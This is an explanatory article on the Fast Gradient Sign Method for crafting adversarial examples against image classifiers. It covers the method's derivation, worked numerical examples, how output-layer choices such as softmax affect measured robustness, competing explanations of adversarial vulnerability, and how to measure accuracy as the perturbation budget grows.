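# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and the Effect of Output-Layer Design on Classifier Robustness

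## Classifiers, output layers and adversarial examples

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a procedure for making a trained classifier give wrong answers by changing its input very slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to produce such inputs. It is also one of the least computationally demanding tests of how a classifier behaves when someone tampers with its input. It applies to any model whose output has a gradient with respect to its input, though most of the published work concerns neural networks that label images.

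### From pixels to a predicted class

MNIST is a standard benchmark of handwritten digit images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). Listed in a row, these numbers form a vector, $x$, which is the classifier's only input.

The vector then passes through a series of hidden layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last hidden layer produces the internal representation, $h$, which might contain a hundred numbers in a small network. Everything after $h$ is the output layer. It usually begins with another matrix multiplication, which turns $h$ into one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

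Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that a classifier only has to tell 3s, 5s and 8s apart, that the image shows a 3, and that the logits come out as 4.0, 1.6 and 0.1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponentials are about 54.6, 4.95 and 1.11, and their sum is about 60.7, so the probabilities are 0.900, 0.082 and 0.018. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here the 3. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so picking the largest logit would have given the same answer.

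Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the logits, however, raises the probability of the 3 from 0.900 to 0.991, even though the predicted class is the same and the classifier uses no new information about the image. A high softmax probability therefore doesn't by itself show that the decision is hard to overturn.

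Herta and Voigt (2019) point out in *Radial Prediction Layers* that the hidden layers of a softmax classifier have to learn a representation in which flat boundaries can separate the classes. Those flat boundaries correspond to complicated, curved ones in pixel space, where an attacker works.

### One loss and two gradients

Training needs a single number that grows as the classifier gets worse. For softmax classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image with correct class $y$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that class:

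$$L = -\ln p_y$$

Raising this loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct class. In the example above, that probability is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.105. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.693, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6.

The loss depends on the weights and on the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, one per digit, has 89,610 adjustable numbers (weights and added constants), so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is a list of 89,610 slopes. Training averages these slopes over many images and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, while the images stay fixed.

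An attacker does the reverse, keeping the trained weights fixed and working out how the loss would respond to a change in the picture. The input gradient measures this response, and for MNIST it has 784 entries, one for each pixel. If the entry for a pixel is 0.4, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004; if the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, works backwards from the loss through the layers. If it continues to the pixels, it also gives the input gradient, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

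Lecture notes from MIT describe the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation $\delta$, within some permitted set, that maximizes the loss on $x + \delta$. This loss need not be the one used to train the model. Most attacks use the training loss by default, which is harmless with an ordinary softmax network but can be a serious mistake with other output layers.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

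The idea of evading a classifier is older than deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers got past linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and in 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and others ran gradient-based attacks on learned models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew wide attention to the problem in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

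"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image, with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. Finding this change exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the paper approximated it by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. The right weighting is unknown in advance, so the method also had to search over weightings. The whole procedure had to be run separately for each image and wrong label.

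The method worked on every network and sample tested. One MNIST network, with the two hidden layers of 100 units described above, made no errors on its training images and had an error rate of only 1.64% on test images. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice the size of the adversarial changes, caused no errors in this network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%. The network was therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random noise rarely hits but an optimiser finds reliably.

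Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network from the first half, when enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, fooled a network from the second half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At their original, smaller size, the examples fooled it 5.9% of the time, against an ordinary test error of 2.1%. The examples therefore transfer between networks, but how often they do depends heavily on how much distortion the attacker may use.

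Training on adversarial examples looked like a promising remedy, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged it impractical as long as every example required its own constrained optimisation. In December 2014 they proposed FGSM, which fixes the size of the change and tries to increase the classifier's error as much as that size permits, whereas Szegedy's group had fixed the wrong answer and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the input gradient, which takes one run of backpropagation to compute. In the paper's best-known illustration, the classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it, although the two pictures look the same to a human eye. Slides from the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial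 Machine Learning* (2024) reproduce these figures.

### How large a change, and by whom

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a clean image deliberately perturbed to fool a model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also requires the perturbed image to be similar to the original, for example by some measure of distance, and to change the prediction in the way the attacker wants. A stricter definition, useful for measuring robustness, requires that the classifier labels the original correctly, that the altered image still shows the same thing, and that the classifier labels the altered image wrongly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, as in the usual form of FGSM, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

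No program can check the condition that the image should "still show the same thing", so researchers use a numerical limit instead. In work on FGSM, this is the max-norm limit, under which no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, epsilon, also called the perturbation budget.

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The max norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1, while turning one pixel from white to black gives a max norm of 1. By Euclidean length, the first change is larger, at 2.8 compared with 1. An attack that changes every pixel slightly, as FGSM does, therefore has a small max norm.

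Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel already discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences of that order. The panda example used a limit of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding on the scale used by the network, Google's GoogLeNet. For MNIST they allowed 0.25, a visible change. They argued that the pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without trouble. A limit of 0.5 would be meaningless, because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. The size of the limit also depends on the brightness scale. Akhtar and Mian cite tests with limits from 2 to 32, which make sense only if brightness runs from 0 to 255, and which equal roughly 0.008 to 0.125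 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A robustness figure also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, though NIST allows for one who can submit inputs and see the outputs. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto distinguish the two by whether the attacker can compute the gradient. Plain FGSM needs the gradient, so it is a white-box attack. An attacker without access to the weights can still train a substitute model and run FGSM on that. The experiment with the two halves of MNIST suggests that the resulting examples will sometimes fool the target model too.

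White-box attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which few real attackers do. NIST gives testing the worst case as the main reason for studying them. Its definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes any defence into account. Under this definition, a white-box attacker facing an unusual output layer knows about that layer and chooses the attack accordingly.

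### Softmax as one choice among several

A classifier can use an output layer other than softmax without changing its hidden layers. It can give each class its own sigmoid, a function that maps a single score to a probability without regard to the other classes. It can also compare the internal representation with a stored point for each class and favour the nearest, replace softmax's exponential with a polynomial, or represent each class as a code of several bits.

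One reason to want an alternative to softmax is that its probabilities must sum to one for every input. If the digit classifier is shown a photograph of a cat, it still divides all the probability among the ten digits. Herta and Voigt describe this as a closed-world assumption, meaning that every input is assumed to belong to one of the known classes. The classifier could express uncertainty by giving each digit a probability of 0.1, but in practice it is often confident, because the logits come from largely linear operations and tend to spread apart as an input moves away from the training data.

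Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, counting an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A network with a softmax layer erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. Replacing the softmax layer with independent sigmoids, whose probabilities do not have to sum to one, lowered the error rate to 68%, but the average confidence in mistakes was still 87.9%.

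This result does not necessarily apply to adversarial examples. Noise images lie far from anything in the training set, whereas an adversarial example lies very close to an image that the classifier labels correctly. An output layer that assigns low confidence to unfamiliar inputs may therefore do nothing for a familiar digit with slightly altered pixels.

Some alternative output layers score better under FGSM. Herta and Voigt compared softmax on MNIST with their radial prediction layer, which rates each class by distance to a fixed point. Both networks started at about 98.8% accuracy, and the radial one lost much less of it as the perturbation grew. Misclassified inputs may now lie further from each image, so that no change within the budget reaches one. Or they may be as close as before, and the new layer may only make the gradient less useful to the attack, so that a single step along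 its sign misses them while a better attack would find them. Accuracy under FGSM could be identical in the two cases, so a better score under this attack does not by itself show that a classifier is harder to fool.

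## Computing the perturbation, and why it lowers the probability of the correct class

Finding the change within the budget that raises a neural network's loss most is hard, because the loss is a complicated function of all the pixels together. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the image and solves that easier problem exactly.

### The derivation

Write $g_i$ for the entry of the input gradient that belongs to pixel $i$. For a small change $\delta$ the loss is roughly

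$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. Each pixel appears in one term of the sum and has its own limit, so the problem splits into 784 separate ones. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, and no permitted change could contribute more. If $g_i$ is exactly zero, the choice makes no difference to the approximation, and the sign function, which is zero there, leaves the pixel alone. Putting the pixels back together gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published:

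$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) derive the same step for linear classifiers from Hölder's inequality, which in this case limits the change in the score to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

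Suppose an image had only three pixels, with loss gradient entries 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02, and each pixel could change by at most 0.1. FGSM would change the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.052. The third pixel changes as much as the first, although it has a twentieth of the effect. This is because the max norm limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

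If the limit is instead on Euclidean length, it restricts the combined size of the pixel changes, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. A step of this kind with the same Euclidean length as the sign step (0.173) has a larger predicted rise, 0.071, but it would move the first pixel by 0.168, which exceeds the max-norm limit.

### Running the attack

For one image, the procedure is:

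1. Put the model in evaluation mode and run the image forward to get the logits.
2. Compute the loss from the logits and the correct label.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Take the sign of each entry of the gradient.
5. Multiply by epsilon.
6. Add the result to the original image.
7. Clip every pixel to the valid range, here 0 to 1.

A second forward pass on the altered image then gives the new prediction. Programs usually process a batch of images together and backpropagate their average loss. Dividing by the batch size shrinks every gradient but does not change any signs, so the perturbations are the same.

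Clipping has a large effect on MNIST, where most pixels are 0 and cannot get any darker. Wherever the gradient on the black background is negative, clipping cancels the change. The clipped image still solves the linearised problem, since each pixel takes the most favourable value that the budget and the valid range both allow, but the loss rises less than the formula predicts.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the true label, which they call mildly pessimistic but reasonable, given how accurate modern networks are. An attacker without labels can use the model's own prediction instead. The two choices give identical perturbations on images that the model classifies correctly. On images it misclassifies, using the true label pushes the model further from the right answer, while using the predicted label pushes it away from its mistake and sometimes onto the right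 answer. Accuracy under attack can therefore be slightly higher with predicted labels, even though the model is no more robust.

The gradient is computed with the network in evaluation mode because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, so a gradient computed in that mode belongs to a thinned network rather than the one under test. Batch normalisation rescales hidden values during training using statistics of the current batch, so the gradient for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Evaluation mode removes both effects. Gradient computation is controlled by a separate setting, which has to stay on.

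**The units of epsilon.** Many training programs normalise the pixels before the network receives them. For MNIST, they usually subtract 0.1307 and divide by 0.3081. A change of 0.1 in brightness is then a change of about 0.325 in the normalised input, and the valid range runs from about −0.42 to 2.82. Someone who adds 0.1 to the normalised input has tested an epsilon of only 0.031 in brightness, so the model will seem more robust than it is. Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 is also a mistake, since it changes the image even when epsilon is zero. It is safest to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on unnormalised pixels throughout. Published values of epsilon also depend on preprocessing. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but they applied it to preprocessed images with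 a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

**Targeted or untargeted.** For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as if the wanted class $t$ were the correct label and moves so as to reduce it:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

The targeted version requires both changes from the untargeted version, the label and the minus sign. A program that changes the label but keeps the plus sign pushes the image away from the intended class.

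### A worked example with 784 pixels

A logistic classifier that separates 3s from 7s computes a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, and gives the class 3 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose each of its 784 weights is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 3 has a score of 3. The probability of the correct class is then 0.953.

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of the 3. Since $1-p$ is positive, the gradient and the weight have opposite signs at every pixel, so FGSM darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones. At a budget of 0.1, each pixel lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92, to −0.92. The probability of the 3 falls to 0.285, and the classifier labels the image a 7.

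Random changes of exactly the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the 784 contributions of 0.005 mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. To overturn the decision, the noise would have to produce a shift of more than 21 standard deviations. (These figures ignore clipping.)

| Budget | Score after FGSM | Probability of the 3 | Standard deviation of the shift from random signs |
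|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.953 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 2.02 | 0.883 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.739 | 0.07 |
| 0.0765 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | 0.285 | 0.14 |

The decision flips at a budget of about 0.0765, the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights (3/39.2). For a two-class linear classifier, this ratio is the margin, the max-norm distance from the image to the decision boundary.

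Goodfellow and colleagues show that with $n$ features and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Its effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, while its max norm stays at $\epsilon$. The typical effect of a perturbation of the same size with random signs grows only with the square root of that number. With 784 pixels, the sign step is 28 times as strong as such noise, which fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that a network could withstand noise larger than the adversarial changes that made it fail.

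The straight-line approximation greatly underestimates the rise in loss in this example. The loss starts at 0.049, and the approximation gives a rise of 0.186. The actual rise is 1.207, over six times as much, because the loss gets steeper as the probability of the correct class falls. The attack is still optimal because the loss depends on the image only through the score and always rises when the score falls, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. FGSM needs the gradient's signs to be right but doesn't use the predicted size of the rise.

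### More than two classes

With several classes and linear scores, each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and its own logit $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Writing out the softmax turns the cross-entropy loss into

$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the first term with respect to the image is $-w_y$. The gradient of the second is the average of all the weight vectors, each weighted by the probability of its class. Because the probabilities sum to one, $w_y$ can be written as $\sum_k p_k w_k$ with every $w_k$ replaced by $w_y$, and the two terms combine into

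$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

Moving the input along $w_k - w_y$ raises the logit of a wrong class $k$ relative to that of the correct class $y$. The gradient is the sum of these directions over the wrong classes, each weighted by the class's current probability. The same formula holds for a deep network near a given image if $w_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to the input.

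In the example with the 3, the 5 and the 8, the probabilities were 0.900, 0.082 and 0.018. The gradient is therefore 0.082 times the direction towards the 5 plus 0.018 times the direction towards the 8. The sign function discards the overall scale, so only the ratio of these two weights matters, and the weight for the 5 is about four and a half times the weight for the 8.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that the attacker only needs one wrong logit to exceed the correct one. A blend is not always the quickest way to do that. Their alternative treats each wrong class as a separate two-class problem against the correct class, finds the sign step that closes the gap between the two logits fastest, and keeps the step that leaves a wrong logit furthest above the correct one.

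Because FGSM's gradient blends the wrong classes, the one-step attack can miss an adversarial example within its budget even when the model is linear apart from its softmax. Suppose that an image has 100 pixels, the budget is 0.1 per pixel, and the correct class, 3, leads the 5 by 2.4 logits and the 8 by 3.9. The 5's weights exceed the 3's by 0.25 at every pixel, while the 8's weights are 1.25 below the 3's at five pixels and equal to them elsewhere. Brightening all 100 pixels would raise the 5 by 2.5 logits relative to the 3, just enough to overtake it. But at the five pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ, the blended gradient is slightly negative, because the 8's larger weight difference more than offsets its lower probability. FGSM therefore darkens those five pixels and brightens the rest. Relative to the 3, the 5 gains only 2.25 logits and the 8 only 0.625, so the classifier still predicts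 3.

Targeted FGSM aimed at the 5 would have found it. The class that currently has most of the probability, here the correct one, dominates the gradient of the loss for a target class, so the step goes almost straight from the 3 toward the 5. Trying every wrong class as a target strengthens the test and takes only one backward pass per class.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attacked a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2. FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 42.01%, while their one-step pairwise attack reduced it to 28.43%. The pairwise attack lost this advantage when both attacks took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. Accuracy was then 6.34% under the iterative version of FGSM and 7.36% under the iterative pairwise attack.

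### When the step is exact

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation in the max-norm box. There is only one wrong class, so the sign of the gradient in the formula above depends only on $w_k - w_y$, which is the same everywhere in the box. This holds for any loss that rises whenever the score of the correct class falls, and it still holds with clipping.

With three or more classes the step loses this guarantee, as the 100-pixel case shows, but a weaker one remains. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that for softmax on linear scores the untargeted step never lowers the loss, whatever the budget. This is because the loss is a convex function of the image, which means it curves upwards and never drops below its straight-line approximation. The real rise is therefore at least as large as the predicted one,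 as in the logistic example.

The same curvature works against a targeted attack. The attacker is trying to reduce a loss that curves upwards, so the loss falls by less than the gradient predicts, and a long step can pass the minimum, after which the loss rises again. Dou and colleagues therefore prove only that the targeted step does not raise this loss when the budget is below a certain bound. Above the bound the step may still help, as it always does for a linear model with two classes. They also used a ten-step version of the attack to make a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 classify cats as dogs. The success rate rose until the step size reached 0.015 and fell beyond that, so a targeted attack that becomes less effective with larger steps is not evidence of a bug.

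The guarantees are even more limited for deep networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common kind of hidden unit, passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the perturbation doesn't change the sign of any unit's input, a ReLU network acts as a linear function, and the result for linear scores carries over. For networks with one hidden layer, Dou and colleagues show that no sign changes if epsilon is smaller than the smallest absolute input to any hidden unit, divided by the largest sum of absolute weights feeding a unit. If the smallest absolute input is 0.01 and the largest weight sum is 40, the guarantee holds only for epsilon below 0.00025. A layer with hundreds of units will often include a few with inputs that close to zero, so the theorem is of little use for values of epsilon such as 0.1. Dou and colleagues describe their result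 as proof that FGSM can fool any such network within a certain regime, but the theorem guarantees only a rise in the loss, which need not change the predicted class.

Beyond that range, the case for the step is empirical. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues split the change in a network's output into a part due to the slope and a part due to units switching on or off, and argue that the first part dominates when the perturbation is small. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of one MNIST network as they moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction. The curves were clearly piecewise linear, and once the predicted label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

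### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their attack as evidence that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. They argued that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough features. Earlier speculation had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the part of the curve that is almost straight.

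Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models. They generated examples on a deep network and ran them through a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its output. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a shallow radial network, which responds to distance from stored points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that networks trained on the same task all resemble one underlying linear classifier, though they conceded that this does not explain every shared mistake.

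Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument from dimension. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score. If the digit in the worked example had twice the resolution in each direction, with weights and pixel values of the same typical size, the sign step would move the score by 15.68 instead of 3.92. The score itself would be about 12 instead of 3, so the decision would still flip at a budget of 0.0765.

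Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier, a support vector machine, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length and stepped along the gradient itself, not its sign. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits required a length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions.

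This is a sound objection to the claim that high dimension makes a classifier fragile. The comparison with noise still holds, because the effect of random signs grows more slowly with dimension than either the score or the effect of FGSM. Dimension therefore explains why a classifier can be far more sensitive to a chosen direction than to a random one, but not why the chosen change is too small to notice.

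Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to each pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a human observer could not name the class of the resulting image either. Linear behaviour is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

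Their own explanation is geometric. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary can cut this sheet in the right place but tilt so close to the data on either side that a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary reduces accuracy very little. In one calculation, where the variance along that direction is one in a million, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

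Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained a classifier without regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting quirks of its training data). The classifier fitted the corrupted images perfectly. The angle between its weight vector and the line joining the two class averages was 97% of a right angle, compared with 3% with regularisation, and barely visible changes to an image made it misclassify. On the real 3s and 7s, the angle rose from 5% to 92% of a right angle as they weakened the penalty.

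All of this evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same tilt. Even for linear models, the remedy was fragile. After a routine rescaling of the pixels, the regularised classifier that performed best on test images was tilted by 95%.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined deep ReLU networks, which consist of many linear pieces joined at the edges. Their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. They compared the line from an image to its FGSM version with lines in random directions. The FGSM line had many crossings, usually more than the random lines. This contradicts the linear explanation if that explanation means that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece.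 With normal training on one of their two image sets, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the images had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation, but they acknowledge that the argument does not need strict linearity, only a reasonably constant gradient between the image and the adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described their logit curves as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ran a second test, which compared the gradient at the image with the gradients on the linear pieces between it and the adversarial example. The average error was above 250%. This result is more damaging than the first, although the measure does not separate changes in size from changes in direction. If every entry of the gradient doubled, the measure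 would give an error of 100% even though all the signs were still right.

A third observation is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, so the more robust networks were more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robust training happens to remove pieces, or some third factor causes both.

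### Why the step can work even if the explanation is wrong

The rise in the loss under FGSM equals the average slope of the loss along the straight path from the original image to the altered one, multiplied by the path's length. The attack succeeds only if that average is large enough for the altered image to cross the decision boundary. This can happen even if the gradient changes considerably and the path crosses many linear pieces, as long as the gradient's signs at the original image still roughly indicate which direction increases the loss. This condition concerns a single direction from a single image, and anyone with the model can check it by running the attack.

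The success of FGSM is weak evidence for the broader claim that linearity causes adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues took it as support that a method requiring so little computation works. But a short step along the signs of the gradient would also cross a tilted decision boundary close to the data, whatever caused the tilt. Both explanations predict that the attack will work on ordinary networks, so its success cannot distinguish between them.

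A failed step also does not show that an image has no adversarial examples nearby. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST network with a plain softmax output. At a budget of 0.2, it classified 42% of the test images correctly under FGSM but only 5% under PGD, which takes many small steps and here started from 100 random points for each image. For at least 37% of the test images, then, an adversarial example existed within the budget, but the single step did not produce it.

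## Measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows

The 42% accuracy that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured under FGSM at a budget of 0.2 estimates one point on what *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the robustness–perturbation curve. For each budget, the curve gives the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under any change within that budget. Computing it exactly would require finding the best attack on every input, which is infeasible for most neural networks. FGSM is only one attack, so the true curve may lie well below the one measured with it.

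### Producing the curve

FGSM needs only one backward pass per image for the whole curve, because it uses the gradient at the original image, which does not depend on epsilon. The program stores the signs of that gradient and, for each budget, repeats only the multiplication by epsilon and the steps after it. Eight budgets require one backward pass and nine forward passes per image, including the one on the clean image.

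The curve starts at a budget of zero, where it must match the clean accuracy from an ordinary test run. If it doesn't, the attack program is altering the images in some unintended way.

Undefended networks often lose most of their accuracy at very small budgets, so the grid of test budgets should be finest there. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) attacked an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 92.08% to 41.54% at a budget of 0.005, little more than one brightness level out of 255. A grid that doubles at each step from 1/255 to 128/255 covers both the steep part of the curve and the tail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input.

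Every point on the accuracy curve should use the same test images. If each budget used a fresh sample, the curve could rise or fall by chance. Using the same images also lets the tester record the budgets at which the attack worked on each image.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) gives formulas for two common ways to score an attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns wrong, so it excludes images the classifier had already mislabelled.

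The error rate under attack and the attack success rate can be very different. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM with a budget of 2/255 lowered the accuracy of one undefended version from 76.8% to 40.7%. The error rate under attack was therefore 59.3%, but the attack success rate was about 47%, assuming that the attack corrected none of the network's mistakes.

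An image that the model misclassifies before the attack should count as wrong at every budget on the accuracy curve, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. A program that checks only the altered images may count a few of these originally misclassified images as correct because the attack happened to push them into the right class.

An accuracy of $a$ measured on $N$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images, ±1.0 with 10,000 and ±0.4 with 50,000. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) used 1,000 random ImageNet images. Its networks had a clean accuracy of about 80% on these images, so even the starting points of its curves are uncertain by about ±2.5 percentage points.

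This interval accounts only for the random choice of images, but training is random too. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights and a different order of training images. On 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255, FGSM produced error rates of 65% and 66%. These rates are close, but two runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and a network with an unusual output layer may train less consistently. A comparison of output layers should train each version several times and show the range of accuracies at every budget.

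### What a given epsilon means

A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The same change is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that some networks use. Another common budget, 4/255, is about 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The size of a budget also depends on the norm used to measure it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists FGSM and PGD in the same table, but under different norms. At 64/255, FGSM could change every pixel by that much, while PGD had an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all the pixel changes to 64/255. This is why a 56-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 20.9% under FGSM and about 94% under PGD, even though PGD is the stronger attack.

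The same epsilon isn't equally severe on different image sets, even with the same scale and norm. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST digits under noise of up to 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Recognising a small colour photograph depends on much finer differences in shade than reading a handwritten digit does. When Manchingal ran FGSM on ordinary convolutional networks at a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 94.82% on MNIST and 20.88% on CIFAR-10.

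ImageNet has the added difficulty of similar classes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an attack on ImageNet can succeed merely by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Chance accuracy is also lower, at 0.1% instead of the 10% of a ten-class dataset.

Researchers use different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a fixed budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 4/255, as does the ranking it draws on from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. A fixed budget makes results comparable, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that which of two models looks more robust can change with the budget.

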